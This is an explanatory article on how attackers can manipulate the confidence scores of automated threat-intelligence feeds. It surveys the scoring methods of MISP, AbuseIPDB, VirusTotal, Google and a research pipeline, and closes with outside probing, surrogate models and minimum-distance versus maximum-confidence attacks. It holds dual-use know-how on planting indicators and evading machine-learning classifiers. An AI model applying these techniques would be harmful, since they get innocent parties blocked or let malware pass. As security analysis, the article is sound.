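# Attacks on the confidence scores of automated threat feeds, and how to test against them

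## Threat feeds, confidence scores and what an attacker wants from them

A threat feed is a regularly updated, machine-readable list of indicators. An indicator is an observable sign of possible malicious activity, such as an IP address, a domain, a URL or a file's hash (its digital fingerprint). Companies sell feeds, volunteers compile free ones, and some industries and governments run their own. TechTarget's *Top open source and commercial threat intelligence feeds* lists firewalls, log-monitoring systems and endpoint-protection software among the tools that read feeds directly.

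Many feeds attach a confidence score to each entry, a number or grade for how strongly a system rates the indicator as malicious. Software usually calculates the score and other software often acts on it, so a high enough score can block an address from a network before anyone has looked at the evidence. An attacker who can influence the score can therefore influence what the network blocks.

### From a sensor to a blocked address

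Suppose a hospital's intrusion detection system logs several hundred failed logins from 203.0.113.7 (an address reserved for examples). The log entry is of little use to anyone else until an analyst picks the attacker's address out of the ordinary traffic around it, removes internal names and writes the result in a shared format. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations who do this routinely, and found the work still largely manual. Only five used machine learning for it, and 13 reported trouble isolating malicious indicators from noisy data. If an analyst extracts the wrong address, every recipient gets a false alarm.

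The common exchange format is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), and its companion protocol, TAXII, carries the records from server to subscriber. The standards body OASIS approved the current versions of both in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). A STIX record can include provenance, meaning where an indicator came from and which sources it passed through, but it doesn't have to. The corrected text of the standard makes the field for the creator's identity optional and explicitly lets creators omit it to stay anonymous (OASIS, 2025).

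A scoring system then processes the record. It may check for corroboration, which is support from another source and adds evidence only if that source is independent. It may also count sightings, which are reports that someone has seen the listed address again, and apply decay, which lowers the score as time passes without a new sighting. Formulas vary widely. Under the *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), an address that the scoring organisation's own sensors have also seen normally scores 90 out of 100. In this example, 203.0.113.7 scores 90.

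The feed publishes the entry to its subscribers, including a bank on another continent. (The IP reputation feed from CrowdSec (2026) updates every hour and labels each address malicious or suspicious, along with the company's confidence.) The bank has set an enforcement threshold, the score or status at which its system blocks an indicator without human review. It also keeps an allowlist of items that the system will not block, whatever their score. The address scores above the threshold and is not on the allowlist, so the firewall drops its connections.

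Firewall rules can also introduce errors at this last step. Cloudflare's *Threat intelligence fields* explains that its firewall merges seven days of activity for an address into one set of values per field. A rule that looks for Chinese-origin activity against banks will also match an address where the Chinese origin and the bank target come from two unrelated events. Cloudflare advises customers to run rules that combine fields in log mode first.

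When a bank uses a threat feed entry based on a hospital's log, nobody at the bank has seen that log. In Help Net Security's *Your threat feed is someone else's database* (2026), the head of GitHub's Dependabot team points out that a feed is built on other people's processes and judgement, and that mistakes upstream will eventually happen. Dependabot watches more than 30 million code repositories for dangerous dependencies.

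Some systems allow automatic action on very few items. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns malware-analysis results into STIX records and allows automatic blocking only for items that a second source supports. In a test, 48 of 489 objects qualified for automatic blocking, but the team did not connect the pipeline to a working blocklist.

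### Confidence, severity and priority

Confidence concerns whether a claim is true, and severity is how much harm the threat would do if it were real. A team can be nearly certain that a password-guessing attempt is real but too clumsy to do much harm, or think a rumour of an attack on a power grid is probably false even though such an attack would be grave. Priority is a third measure, the order in which a team responds to threats. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) derives it from severity and the likelihood of exploitation.

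Working systems do mix these up. Kekatos and colleagues describe a connector, already in their deployment, that took its confidence value from CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws:

confidence = min(10 × CVSS, 100)

A flaw with severity 9.8 would get a confidence of 98, even if the scan that reported it was unreliable. (The new model uses the number only as an input to a rough ranking of sources.) If a confidence score uses a formula like this, an attacker can raise it with no extra effort by making a false claim more alarming.

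STIX has a confidence property, a whole number from 0 to 100 that represents the creator's confidence that their data is correct. If the property is missing, the confidence is unspecified, not zero. STIX offers the property on indicators and other objects that contain claims, but not on bare observables, because a plain record of an IP address, for example, contains no claim about that address.

A confidence score can also apply to a claim that something is safe. STIX allows a creator to mark an indicator as benign, and CISA's method then scores how likely the item is to be harmless. A score of 90 then means the item is almost certainly safe, but a program that reads the score without the label will treat it as almost certainly malicious.

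OASIS also maps the number onto five graded scales that analysts use. The table gives the grades for two scores, with the number each grade converts back to in brackets.

| Scale | A score of 72 | A score of 82 |
|---|---|---|
| None / Low / Med / High | High (85) | High (85) |
| 0–10 | 7 (70) | 8 (80) |
| Admiralty credibility, a system for grading human intelligence | Probably true (70) | Confirmed by other sources (90) |
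| Words of estimative probability | Likely / Probable (70) | Highly likely / Almost certain (90) |
| US Director of National Intelligence | Likely / Probable (70) | Very likely / Highly probable (85) |

These conversions can raise a score with no new evidence. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Observed Data SDO*, part of the manual for a commercial threat-intelligence platform, says that the platform stores any incoming value from 70 to 100 as "High" and exports "High" as 85. An entry that came in at 72 therefore leaves at 85, and if the next platform displays Admiralty grades, its analysts read "Confirmed by other sources" although nobody has confirmed it. The entry also now exceeds any enforcement threshold set at 80. EclecticIQ is following the standard's own tables. A contributor to OASIS's *MISP Taxonomies* mailing-list thread was worried about this conversion from "high" to the top Admiralty grade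 and asked, "But was it actually confirmed by other sources?"

### False positives, false negatives and calibration

A false positive is a harmless item that a system rates as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious item that it misses. Suppose a feed rates 1,000 addresses, 50 of which are malicious. It gives 60 addresses a score of 90 and the rest low scores, and the subscriber blocks every address that scores 80 or more. If 45 of the 60 blocked addresses are malicious, the other 15 are false positives, and the 5 malicious addresses that the subscriber didn't block are false negatives.

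Calibration is how closely a confidence score matches the share of claims with that score that prove true. This feed gave 60 claims a score of 90 per cent, but only 45 of them (75 per cent) proved true, so it is overconfident.

If an attacker pushes one more harmless address, such as a rival company's mail server, up to 90, the share of correct entries drops from 75 per cent to just under 74. Calibration is an average over many entries and the attacker needs only one, so a feed can be well calibrated and still be easy to manipulate.

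Feeds list harmless items and miss real threats even when nobody is attacking them. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Digital Hygiene using Historical DNS Data* (2021) examined the blocklist of a DNS firewall, which filters the lookups that turn domain names into addresses. The list held over 300,000 domains, mostly from open feeds. Most were benign, and at least several seemed to be there by mistake. *Survey and Analysis of DNS Filtering Components* (2024) points out that when a filtering service blocks the domains on such lists, a false positive stops users from reaching a legitimate domain.

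*BotScan* (2026) checked well-known services for records of 382 live servers that its researchers had identified as controlling networks of hijacked devices. VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security vendors, missed 82, even though the researchers counted a flag from a single vendor as a detection. They classed 302 as benign according to IBM X-Force, partly because they put every address in that category unless X-Force gave it a risk above 1.0 and tied it to malware, spam or scanning. Some of the 302 may therefore have been unknown to X-Force.

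Delay causes false negatives too. Palo Alto Networks found that open feeds took an average of 20 days to pick up malicious addresses (Help Net Security, *52% of direct-to-IP threats are missing from intelligence feeds*, 2026). The company sells firewalls and was arguing for live inspection of connections, which is a reason to treat the figure with some caution.

### Why anyone would want a high score

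An attacker wants a server that is still in use to score low or go unlisted, because a high score leads firewalls to block its address and the attacker then has to find another one. An attacker has reason to seek a high score only when the block would hurt somebody else, or when the attacker no longer needs the listed item. In either case the result is a planted indicator, meaning an indicator that an attacker causes a feed to list, whether it is harmless, worthless or real.

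An attacker may want subscribers to block a harmless party, such as a competitor, a software-update server or an address shared by thousands of unrelated customers. The subscribers' own firewalls then cut that party off wherever the feed is used. Kekatos and colleagues concede that their gate is vulnerable to this, because a poisoned entry in a trusted feed could give a benign item the status that permits automatic blocking. *On The Vulnerability of Anti-Malware Solutions to DNS Attacks* (2021) describes an experiment that produced the same kind of error inside a single organisation. The researchers forged the replies that a scanning product received from its online malware database, which made the product report every file it scanned as malicious, including parts of the Chrome browser.

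**Reporting discarded infrastructure.** Attackers replace addresses and domains once defenders have listed them, which leaves them with infrastructure they no longer need. They lose nothing by reporting it, and the reports are accurate or were until recently. One benefit to the attacker is that analysts waste time on these reports. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) describes a "Denial-of-Intelligence" attack, in which someone floods a sharing platform with bogus entries while exploiting a common flaw at many targets, so that the first victim's genuine warning is hard to find. High confidence scores make such a flood more harmful because analysts usually review the highest-scored entries first.

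An attacker can also use accurate reports about abandoned servers to build trust. After a long run of them, a false report from the same source may get extra weight. This works only if the scoring system considers a source's record. CISA tells recipients using its method to ignore the submitter's reputation, so building a good record would not help an attacker there.

**Getting a malicious item rated safe.** The attacker wants the feed to rate something dangerous as harmless with high confidence. This helps the attacker more than being absent from the feed, because an analyst may still investigate an unknown address but has little reason to investigate a cleared one. Of the 82 servers VirusTotal missed in the *BotScan* comparison, 76 were unreported and only six had a clean verdict. In the 2021 DNS experiment, the researchers also forged a reply indicating no threat, and a second security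 product passed a known trojan as benign and returned an empty threat report. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) considers an attacker who publishes text claiming that a real vulnerability does not exist or that a valid warning is false.

A defence against one of these aims can help an attacker achieve another. Raising the enforcement threshold protects harmless parties but leaves more malicious addresses unblocked, and a broad allowlist gives attackers an obvious way to avoid being blocked.

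### What attackers control and what they know

The weakest attacker can only send traffic. Anyone with an internet connection can send packets to a sensor, and the sensor will log them. Many platforms also accept reports from outsiders, which lets an attacker directly report a target as malicious.

An attacker who controls a sample, a file that an analysis service will run, can do a little more. The attacker decides which hosts the file contacts, and an automated pipeline may turn those contacts into candidate indicators. Kekatos and colleagues treat an address as context only, and never block on it, if a sample merely contacted it and no second source supports it.

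Almost anyone can supply text to threat feeds, because many systems extract indicators from blogs, forums and social media. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) warns that counterfeit threat text can cause an automated defence to update its policies wrongly and so damage its own rules. Shafee and colleagues rank attacks on these systems by the effort they take. Misleading a classifier with fake posts needs only public tools. Flooding analysts takes sustained activity, and corrupting the data the system will later retrain on takes persistence and text good enough to pass human reviewers.

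The most powerful attacker controls a whole feed, either by running it or by breaking into it, and can set both its entries and their stated confidence. An attacker who can forge a feed's replies to a subscriber, as in the DNS experiment, has much the same power over that one subscriber.

An attacker's knowledge of a scoring system can vary independently of their control over it. Shafee and colleagues divide what an attacker might know about a machine-learning system into its training data, input features, learning algorithm, training objective and final parameters. They assume an attacker who knows none of these for certain but can guess several from common practice and build a surrogate model, a copy trained to imitate the target. Other scoring systems leave far less to guess. CISA published its decision steps and the resulting numbers in full, so an attacker can read which kind of support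 is worth 50 and which is worth 90. The attacker still doesn't know where the sensors are or what is on the known-good list, both of which determine how a particular address is treated.

It is hard to establish how often anyone does this in practice. Shafee and colleagues note that confirmed cases of adversaries poisoning threat-intelligence platforms rarely become public. They cite looser evidence from web forums, where criminals have repeatedly announced data breaches that were invented or recycled from old leaks, and some of these claims reached feeds before anyone had checked them. Much of the evidence on manipulated scores therefore comes from experiments on test systems, where the researchers chose what the attacker could do. The shortage of public cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a planted indicator looks much like the honest mistakes that feeds publish, and a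 subscriber who finds a wrong entry will usually delete it without asking who put it there.

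## How a confidence score is calculated and which indicators score highest

Most published scoring methods work in one of four ways. Some set an initial score from the publisher's labels for an indicator and lower it over time. Others combine the ratings of several feeds, count the people or antivirus programs that have flagged an item, or use fixed rules to sort items into statuses such as "corroborated". Each method relies on different evidence, so an attacker would have to fake different things to get the top rating from each.

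### Labels and decay in MISP

MISP is open-source software that organisations use to exchange indicators directly. Any member can publish, and a record may pass through several organisations' servers before anyone acts on it. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (Iklody, Wagener and colleagues, 2018) describes a score for MISP indicators, designed mostly at the Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg (CIRCL). By January 2018, one sharing community that CIRCL ran had 1,646 users from 845 organisations, too many for all the members to know each other.

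The calculation begins with a base score between 0 and 100. The original design gives it two parts:

base score = (tag weight × tags) + (source weight × source confidence)

Here "tags" is a number from 0 to 1 calculated from the labels on the indicator, and source confidence is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the recipient trusts the publisher. The two weights add up to 100. However, according to CIRCL's training slides *MISP and Decaying of Indicators* (2024), the current implementation uses only the labels, not source confidence.

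The labels come from shared vocabularies in which each grade has a value. "Completely reliable" is worth 100, for example, and "usually reliable" 75. MISP takes a weighted average:

tags = sum of (label value × label weight) ÷ sum of (100 × label weight)

Suppose an indicator has the labels "completely reliable" (100) for its source and "probably true" (75) for the claim. The community gives source labels a weight of 20 and credibility labels a weight of 80. Then tags = (100 × 20 + 75 × 80) ÷ (100 × 100) = 0.8, and the base score is 80. Iklody and colleagues suggest giving a label more weight if the community uses it regularly, but a label's popularity may have little to do with its accuracy.

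Publishers can choose these labels themselves. If a publisher marks its own indicator "completely reliable" and "confirmed by other sources", both worth 100, the base score is 100. A recipient can change the weights or ignore a vocabulary. But without the source term, the formula gives the same labels the same value whether they come from a national response team or a new member.

*Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues, 2019) includes a parameter for reducing trust in a well-regarded organisation after an attacker has taken it over. The paper leaves for future research how a system could learn a source's reliability from what that source has published.

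Sources of unknown reliability can also score fairly high. CIRCL's slides give both "fairly reliable" and "reliability cannot be judged" a value of 50, though the second value has a question mark. Iklody and colleagues leave a similar label, "confidence cannot be evaluated", out of the calculation.

MISP then reduces the base score over time:

score = base × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

In this formula, t is the time since the last sighting or update. The lifetime τ (tau) is the time the score takes to reach zero, and δ (delta) is the decay speed. When δ is 1, the score falls in a straight line. With a smaller δ, the score stays high at first and drops steeply near the end, while a larger δ makes it drop steeply at the start and then level off. The table shows the score for a base of 80 and a lifetime of 30 days.

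| Decay speed δ | Day 6 | Day 15 | Day 24 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77 | 60 | 29 | 0 |
| 1 | 64 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 44 | 23 | 8 | 0 |

When δ is 1, the score on day 24 is 80 × (1 − 24/30) = 16. A single sighting that day resets t to zero and restores the score to 80. According to MISP's *Decaying Of Indicators* (2019), every added sighting restores the score and restarts the decay.

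This makes old entries easy to keep active. If a subscriber sets its enforcement threshold at 60, the entry in this example drops below it after seven and a half days, so one sighting a week would keep the address blocked indefinitely. Users, scripts and intrusion detection systems can all submit sightings, and one sighting restores the score as fully as a thousand would. CIRCL's slides propose that each sighting add a fixed amount instead, so that a surge would count for more than an occasional report.

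The right lifetime depends on the type of indicator. Iklody and colleagues suggest seven days for the address of a hacked web server, assuming the internet provider gives its customer a week to clean the machine. After that, the address may pass to somebody innocent. A file hash always refers to the same file, so their example for malware uses a lifetime of 60 days and a δ of 0.3. A hash that starts at 80 would still score about 42 on day 48. Hashes can also be false positives, because malware sometimes contains a legitimate file whose hash somebody then shares as malicious.

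MISP also accepts sightings that report a false positive or give an expiry date. In 2019, the MISP project listed support for both in the decay model as future work. CIRCL's slides from October 2024 still list it among planned improvements: "False positive Sightings should somehow reduce the score". On that evidence, an ordinary sighting could fully restore a score, but a correction did not lower it. An operator who relies on corrections needs to check how the installed version handles them.

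Corrections were also rare. By January 2018 the CIRCL community had shared more than a million data items and recorded 10,219 sightings, of which 30 were confirmed false positives. At most about 1 per cent of the items had any sightings. For the rest, only the labels and the passing of time could determine the score.

The formula also has no term for who depends on an address. The sample output in CIRCL's slides, which is only an illustration, gives a score of 54 to 8.8.8.8, Google's public DNS resolver. A subscriber who blocked that address could stop many of its own machines from finding any website.

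### Combining several feeds

Analysts can compare feeds with one another instead of trusting a publisher's labels. *Scoring model for IoCs by combining open intelligence feeds* (Ermerins and van Noort, 2020) describes a model for scoring IP addresses that is meant to reduce false positives. Ermerins and van Noort, then students in Amsterdam, collected 25,019 distinct addresses from four open feeds over two weeks.

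The model first gives each feed a source confidence, based on four measures that run from 0 to 1:

- Extensiveness is the share of four kinds of context that the feed supplies with its entries: the time of the last sighting, the number of sightings, a description of the threat and the feed's own confidence score.
- Timeliness is how quickly the feed lists an address compared with the first feed to list it.
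- Completeness is the feed's share of all the addresses collected.
- The allowlist score falls as more of the feed's addresses turn out to belong to popular domains. It is 1 − (overlap ÷ 10 per cent)², so it reaches zero when a tenth of the feed is on the allowlist.

Ermerins and van Noort gave completeness a weight of zero in the end, because a huge feed full of errors would benefit from it. With their other weights, the formula becomes:

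source confidence = (0.8 × extensiveness + 0.6 × timeliness + 1 × allowlist score) ÷ 2.4

| Feed | Extensiveness | Timeliness | Allowlist score | Source confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseIPDB | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Binary Defense | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C&C Tracker | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Cyber Cure | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Only the allowlist score checks whether a feed's entries are correct, and it only catches mistakes about well-known sites. An entirely invented feed could therefore get the maximum on all four scores if it filled in every kind of context, avoided popular domains and listed addresses that no other feed has. The only feed to list an address is automatically the fastest to list it, so the invented feed's timeliness would be 1, and so would its source confidence. The study doesn't report anyone trying this, but it follows from the formula.

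The model next calculates a separate score for the address from each feed that lists it. It multiplies the feed's own score by MISP's decay formula, with a lifetime of seven days and a δ of 0.5. If the feed gives no score, the model assumes complete certainty and relies on the lower extensiveness measure to compensate. It then combines the feeds:

final score = sum of (c² × s) ÷ sum of c

Here c is a feed's source confidence and s is its decayed score for the address. If AbuseIPDB has just listed an address with its top score and no other feed lists it, the final score is 0.91. If Binary Defense then lists the address, the score falls to (0.91² + 0.67²) ÷ (0.91 + 0.67), or about 0.81.

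The extra listing has lowered the score, although two feeds that agree should be more convincing than one. Ermerins and van Noort acknowledge the flaw and suggest two separate scores, one for whether an address was ever malicious and one for how recent the evidence is. The flaw could help an attacker whose server is already on a good feed. A subscriber with a threshold of 0.85 would block the server at 0.91, then stop blocking it once a listing on a weaker feed lowered the score below the threshold.

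The model also handles old entries poorly. Binary Defense gave no dates and removed no addresses during the three weeks the students checked it. Without dates, the model treated each daily download as a new sighting. The score of one address fell slightly every day and then jumped back, which Ermerins and van Noort call a decay loop. An address can stay in such a loop for as long as the feed lists it, even if the machine behind it has been clean for years.

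The practical test followed only four addresses from a web server's logs for a week. It shows how the scores change but doesn't measure whether the model reduces false positives. The feeds also overlapped less than the design assumes. C&C Tracker shared no addresses with the other feeds, and most addresses appeared on only one list, so most scores depended on a single source. When several feeds list the same address, they may be repeating the same original report.

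### Counting reports and antivirus engines

AbuseIPDB, which scored best in the Amsterdam comparison, relies on its users to report addresses that have attacked them. According to AbuseIPDB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its confidence rating runs from 0 to 100, and the calculation starts with the natural logarithm of the number of distinct user reports. Each report loses weight as it ages, and the site recalculates the ratings every day. Reports from webmasters and from people who support the site count for slightly more.

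Because of the logarithm, each extra report adds less than the one before. Going from 10 reports to 100 adds about 2.3 to the starting value, the same as going from 1 to 10. AbuseIPDB's explanation leaves out the scaling that turns this value into a rating, so readers can't calculate an exact rating from the published details.

AbuseIPDB says it designed the formula so that no single reporter can overpower a rating. This protection comes from counting distinct users, because the logarithm only limits the effect of large numbers of reports and leaves the first few with the most influence. The protection therefore depends on how well the site can tell whether several accounts belong to the same person.

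AbuseIPDB's *Reporting Policy* requires each report to describe in detail an attack from the past 60 days. Users may not report UDP traffic, because a sender can forge the source address. They may report TCP connections only if the two machines completed the opening exchange of messages, which is hard to do from a forged address. The policy also bans reports based on AbuseIPDB's own rating, which would be circular. These rules keep honest users from reporting the wrong address, but they do less to stop dishonest users, who can make up the attack they describe. AbuseIPDB can remove reports and suspend users who abuse the system.

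According to its developer documentation, AbuseIPDB leaves every address with a confidence score below 25 out of its downloadable blocklist, so that one or a few strangers can't easily affect a subscriber's network. It recommends blocking only addresses that score 75 or higher. The blocklist's default minimum is 100, and only paying subscribers can lower it.

VirusTotal counts security products instead of users. It uses more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklist services, according to its *How it works*. In the sample file report in VirusTotal's *Reports*, 44 of the 60 products that checked the file flagged it as harmful. This doesn't mean that the file has a 73 per cent chance of being malicious.

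A low count is particularly hard to interpret. If two of 60 products flag a file, they may be wrong, or they may be the first to recognise a new threat. Some products time out or can't read the file type, and "undetected" only means a product found nothing. Users have to decide for themselves how many detections are enough. *BotScan*, for instance, accepted one.

The count can also change quickly. VirusTotal shows a new verdict as soon as a participating company adds a URL to its blocklist, so an error at one company adds a detection. VirusTotal also passes results to the participating companies, which use them to improve their own products, so one company's verdict can influence another's.

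VirusTotal's reports on files and URLs also show a community score, based on votes from registered users. VirusTotal gives more weight to voters with a better reputation, and a negative score means the voters consider the item harmful. A program that reads this score by mistake would rely on users' votes instead of the security companies' verdicts.

### Statuses set by rules

Google uses a more elaborate method in its Threat Intelligence service. The system draws on more than 100 kinds of signal to give an indicator a verdict, which expresses how likely it is to be malicious, and a severity. It then converts the pair into a threat score from 0 to 100:

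| Verdict | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 30–59 | 60–79 | 80–100 |
| Suspicious | 21 | 25 | 29 |

An item with no suspicious signals scores 1, and one that Google has confirmed as safe scores 0. Google also uses machine learning to calculate a separate confidence score, which is one input to the verdict.

Google advises customers to consider blocking indicators that score 80 or higher and to avoid automatically blocking those below 30. Confidence alone can't take an indicator to 80. A server that Google is certain distributes adware stays below 60, while active ransomware infrastructure can score 90 on equally strong evidence. Links to a known hacking group or a current campaign can raise a severe threat's score further. An attacker would therefore have to make a harmless address look both malicious and dangerous to get it into the blocking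 range.

A URL can inherit a threat signal from infrastructure that Google already considers malicious, so an innocent site on the same server might also be affected. Every signal has an expiry date, and Google recalculates an item's score when an important signal expires. Its analysts can also correct a score by hand.

The cap of 29 protects customers against mistakes, but it could also help attackers. Google applies it, for example, to severe malware that matches a rule for legitimate software and to dangerous domains that have been dormant for more than 30 days. If an attacker's file matched a rule for legitimate software by mistake, its score would fall below the range for blocking, however harmful the file was.

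CG-CTI, the pipeline that Kekatos and colleagues built, does without a final number. It runs each malware sample in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the sample does. The resulting STIX objects include the file, the addresses it contacted and the techniques it used, and the system assesses each one along three axes:

- Provenance (p) is how directly the source saw the thing it reports. It is high for behaviour that the sample showed in the sandbox, and low for an address that the sample merely contacted.
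- Corroboration (k) is the number of sources besides the sandbox that have the same item. A hit in an outside feed counts, and so does an alert from another of the organisation's sensors.
- Durability (d) is how hard the item is for an attacker to change. Hashes, addresses, domains and URLs are "atomic" and easy to replace. Techniques are "behavioural" and last longer.

A short rule turns these into a status.

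| Status | Condition | What may happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | k is at least 1 | Automatic blocking |
| Attested | k is 0, and the item is behavioural or has high provenance | Review by an analyst |
| Observed | k is 0, and the item is atomic with low provenance | Kept as background information |

If the sandbox detects a sample stealing passwords but no other source has a matching record, the finding goes to an analyst. If the sample contacts an address that also appears in one outside feed, the system may block the address automatically. Matches in additional sources, or in a more reliable one, would make no further difference.

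Kekatos and colleagues tested the rule on 35 malware samples from seven families, which produced 489 objects. They looked up 168 hashes, addresses and domains in two open feeds and found 48. These 48 account for all the objects that qualified for automatic blocking.

But 34 of those 48 were file hashes that the team found in MalwareBazaar, the public collection that had supplied the samples, so a match was almost guaranteed. Of the 35 samples, 34 had one. Kekatos and colleagues call these matches a consistency check and count only the other 14 as independent evidence. Those 14 were network indicators listed in ThreatFox, a feed of malicious infrastructure. They make up 2.9 per cent of all the objects and about a tenth of the 133 addresses and domains that the team looked up.

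One of the samples was a copy of AgentTesla, a program that steals information. The sandbox recorded its behavior for 160 seconds, and the sample produced 28 objects: the file, 15 network items and 12 techniques. The file's hash became corroborated, and so eligible for blocking, because it was listed in MalwareBazaar, the collection the sample came from, and not because of the sandbox recording. The techniques stayed at attested, so they would have gone to an analyst. The addresses that only the sandbox had recorded stayed at observed.

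The rule requires only that the outside feed lists the item, not that the sources agree on what it is, because the sandbox's and the community's labels matched on malware family in only 30.8 per cent of the labelled cases. This is sensible when labels are so unreliable, but it lets a vague or mistaken entry count as support.

The pipeline converted all 35 sandbox reports into valid STIX, and the median time from submission to result was 157 seconds. A language model also wrote summaries for analysts, which did not affect the statuses. Of its 437 statements, 121 cited a real object. The system marked the 263 that cited nothing as unsupported and deleted the 53 that cited objects that didn't exist.

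The test can't show how often the rule would approve a harmless file, because every sample was malware. Kekatos and colleagues don't claim that the 441 objects that didn't qualify were false positives, and they describe their cut-offs as untuned defaults. Their concession about poisoned feed entries also applies to a harmless item that ThreatFox lists by mistake. They consider agreement between an organisation's own sensors more robust than a match in a single feed. Whether one outside listing justifies automatic blocking depends on how much harm a wrong block would do.

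### What earns a high score

The same false claim can get very different results under these methods. Suppose an attacker gets a harmless address onto one respected feed, with a current date and the strongest labels. MISP's formula would give it a base score of 100, and the Amsterdam model could give it about 0.91. A single report on AbuseIPDB might raise the rating by only a few points, and a single verdict on VirusTotal would add one detection. CG-CTI would allow automatic blocking only if its sandbox had also recorded a sample contacting the address, which an attacker who wrote the sample could arrange.

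CG-CTI and VirusTotal both record SHA-256 hashes, which are harder to fake than some other evidence because there is no known practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An attacker who wants subscribers to block a particular harmless file would have to get that exact file into a collection of malware. The hash would then match correctly, but the claim that the file is malicious would be false.

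None of these sources measured what an attacker would have to spend, so the costs in the table are estimates based on how the methods work.

| Property | Effect on the score | Who can influence it | Likely cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sightings | Restore the full base score in MISP and delay decay in the Amsterdam model | Members, scripts and sensors that report sightings, and anyone whose traffic reaches such a sensor | Low if one sighting is enough, though the attacker has to repeat it before the score decays |
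| Several listings | Raise the count in AbuseIPDB and VirusTotal. One outside source is enough in CG-CTI, and an extra listing can lower the score in the Amsterdam model | Users who file reports, feed operators and security companies | Low for one open feed, higher if the system requires many separate users or companies |
| Trusted source | Increases a feed's weight in the Amsterdam model. MISP's working formula relies on labels instead | The publisher, or an attacker who has broken into its systems | Low if publishers label their own entries, high if the attacker needs a break-in |
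| Observed behaviour | Supports a verdict in Google's system. In CG-CTI it leads to an analyst's review unless another source agrees | The author of the sample, who decides what it does in the sandbox | Moderate, because the attacker has to write a working file and get the system to run it |
| Exact hash match | Qualifies a file for blocking in CG-CTI and can keep its score high for weeks in MISP | Anyone who can get the file into a collection that the system checks | Low if the collection accepts files with little review, but the match affects only that exact file |

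## Probing a scoring system from outside

Unlike MISP and CISA, many commercial systems keep at least part of their scoring method private. An outsider can still learn about the method by probing, which means submitting inputs and watching the outputs to find out what changes the score.

### What the outputs reveal

A hypothetical system scores addresses on two features. The first, r, runs from 0 to 5 and measures the strength of the reports about an address. The second, s, runs from 0 to 10 and measures how closely the address resembles known malicious ones.

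score = 8r + 6s

The score runs from 0 to 100, and the system blocks any address that reaches 60.

If the system shows its scores, an outsider can compare two addresses that differ by one point of r and learn the first weight from the 8-point difference in their scores. One more comparison gives the second weight. Real systems can have thousands of features that interact, but an outsider can still use a numeric score to see whether a change helped and by how much.

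A system that returns only "malicious" or "benign" hides most of this. Raising r from 1 to 2 on an address with an s of 2 moves its score from 20 to 28, but the verdict stays "benign". The outsider learns where the threshold is only when a change moves the score across it. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, while a whole number from 0 to 100 can contain almost seven, so probing with verdicts alone usually takes more queries.

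Side effects are harder to interpret. An attacker who runs a server may notice that a company's network has stopped answering it, but another feed or an employee could have caused the block. If no block appears, the server's address may have scored low or may be on the company's allowlist. A new listing on a public feed is clearer, because it names the item and often gives a score. But it may take hours or days to appear, which slows anyone who wants to adjust the item and try again.

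### From outputs to a surrogate model

With enough inputs and outputs, an outsider can train a surrogate model to give the same answers as the target. This requires collecting a varied set of items and recording the target's answer for each. The outsider can then experiment on the copy, where queries are free and the target's operator can't see them, and submit only the most promising items to the real system.

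A surrogate can be useful without reproducing the target's inner workings. If one built for the made-up system used weights of 7.5 and 6.5, its scores would be slightly wrong for most addresses, but it would still show which changes raise the score and which raise it most.

A feed's subscribers get some of the training data without submitting anything, because every entry is a scored example. Many feeds publish only items rated as suspicious, so subscribers would have to find low-scoring examples elsewhere.

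MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, includes a test of this approach against a Kaspersky antivirus product. Researchers used the product's verdicts to label a collection of malicious and clean files, then trained a surrogate model on them. They altered malware until the surrogate classified it as clean, and most of the altered files also evaded the real model. The researchers couldn't inspect the real model, which ran on Kaspersky's servers, but the software that measured each file's features ran on the user's computer, and they studied it to learn which features the model used.

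### Maximum-confidence and minimum-distance attacks

An attacker who knows roughly how a score works still has to decide how far to push an item. The decision boundary is the line where the verdict changes, which in the made-up system is 8r + 6s = 60. A minimum-distance attack makes the smallest change that gets the item across the boundary. A maximum-confidence attack pushes the item as far past the boundary as possible.

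The table shows both attacks on a harmless address that the attacker wants blocked and on a malicious one that the attacker wants to keep unblocked. Distance here is √(change in r² + change in s²), which assumes that changing either feature by one point takes the attacker the same effort.

| Address | r | s | Score | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, before the attack | 1 | 2 | 20 | – |
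| Harmless, minimum distance | 4.2 | 4.4 | 60 | 4.0 |
| Harmless, maximum confidence | 5 | 10 | 100 | 8.9 |
| Malicious, before the attack | 4 | 8 | 80 | – |
| Malicious, minimum distance | 2.32 | 6.74 | 59 | 2.1 |
| Malicious, maximum confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |

The shortest route changes the two features in proportion to their weights. The harmless address needs another 40 points, and dividing 40 by √(8² + 6²), which is 10, gives a distance of 4. If the attacker could move up to a distance of 5, the highest score they could reach would be 70.

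A minimum-distance attack takes little effort, but its result is easily undone. The harmless address at exactly 60 escapes blocking as soon as its score begins to decay, and a subscriber with a threshold of 80 never blocks it at all. At 100, the same address would stay blocked for longer and on more networks. Aiming for a higher score also leaves room for errors in a surrogate. If the surrogate's scores are 5 points too high, an address aimed at 60 scores only 55 and the attack fails, but an address aimed at 100 scores 95 and is still blocked.

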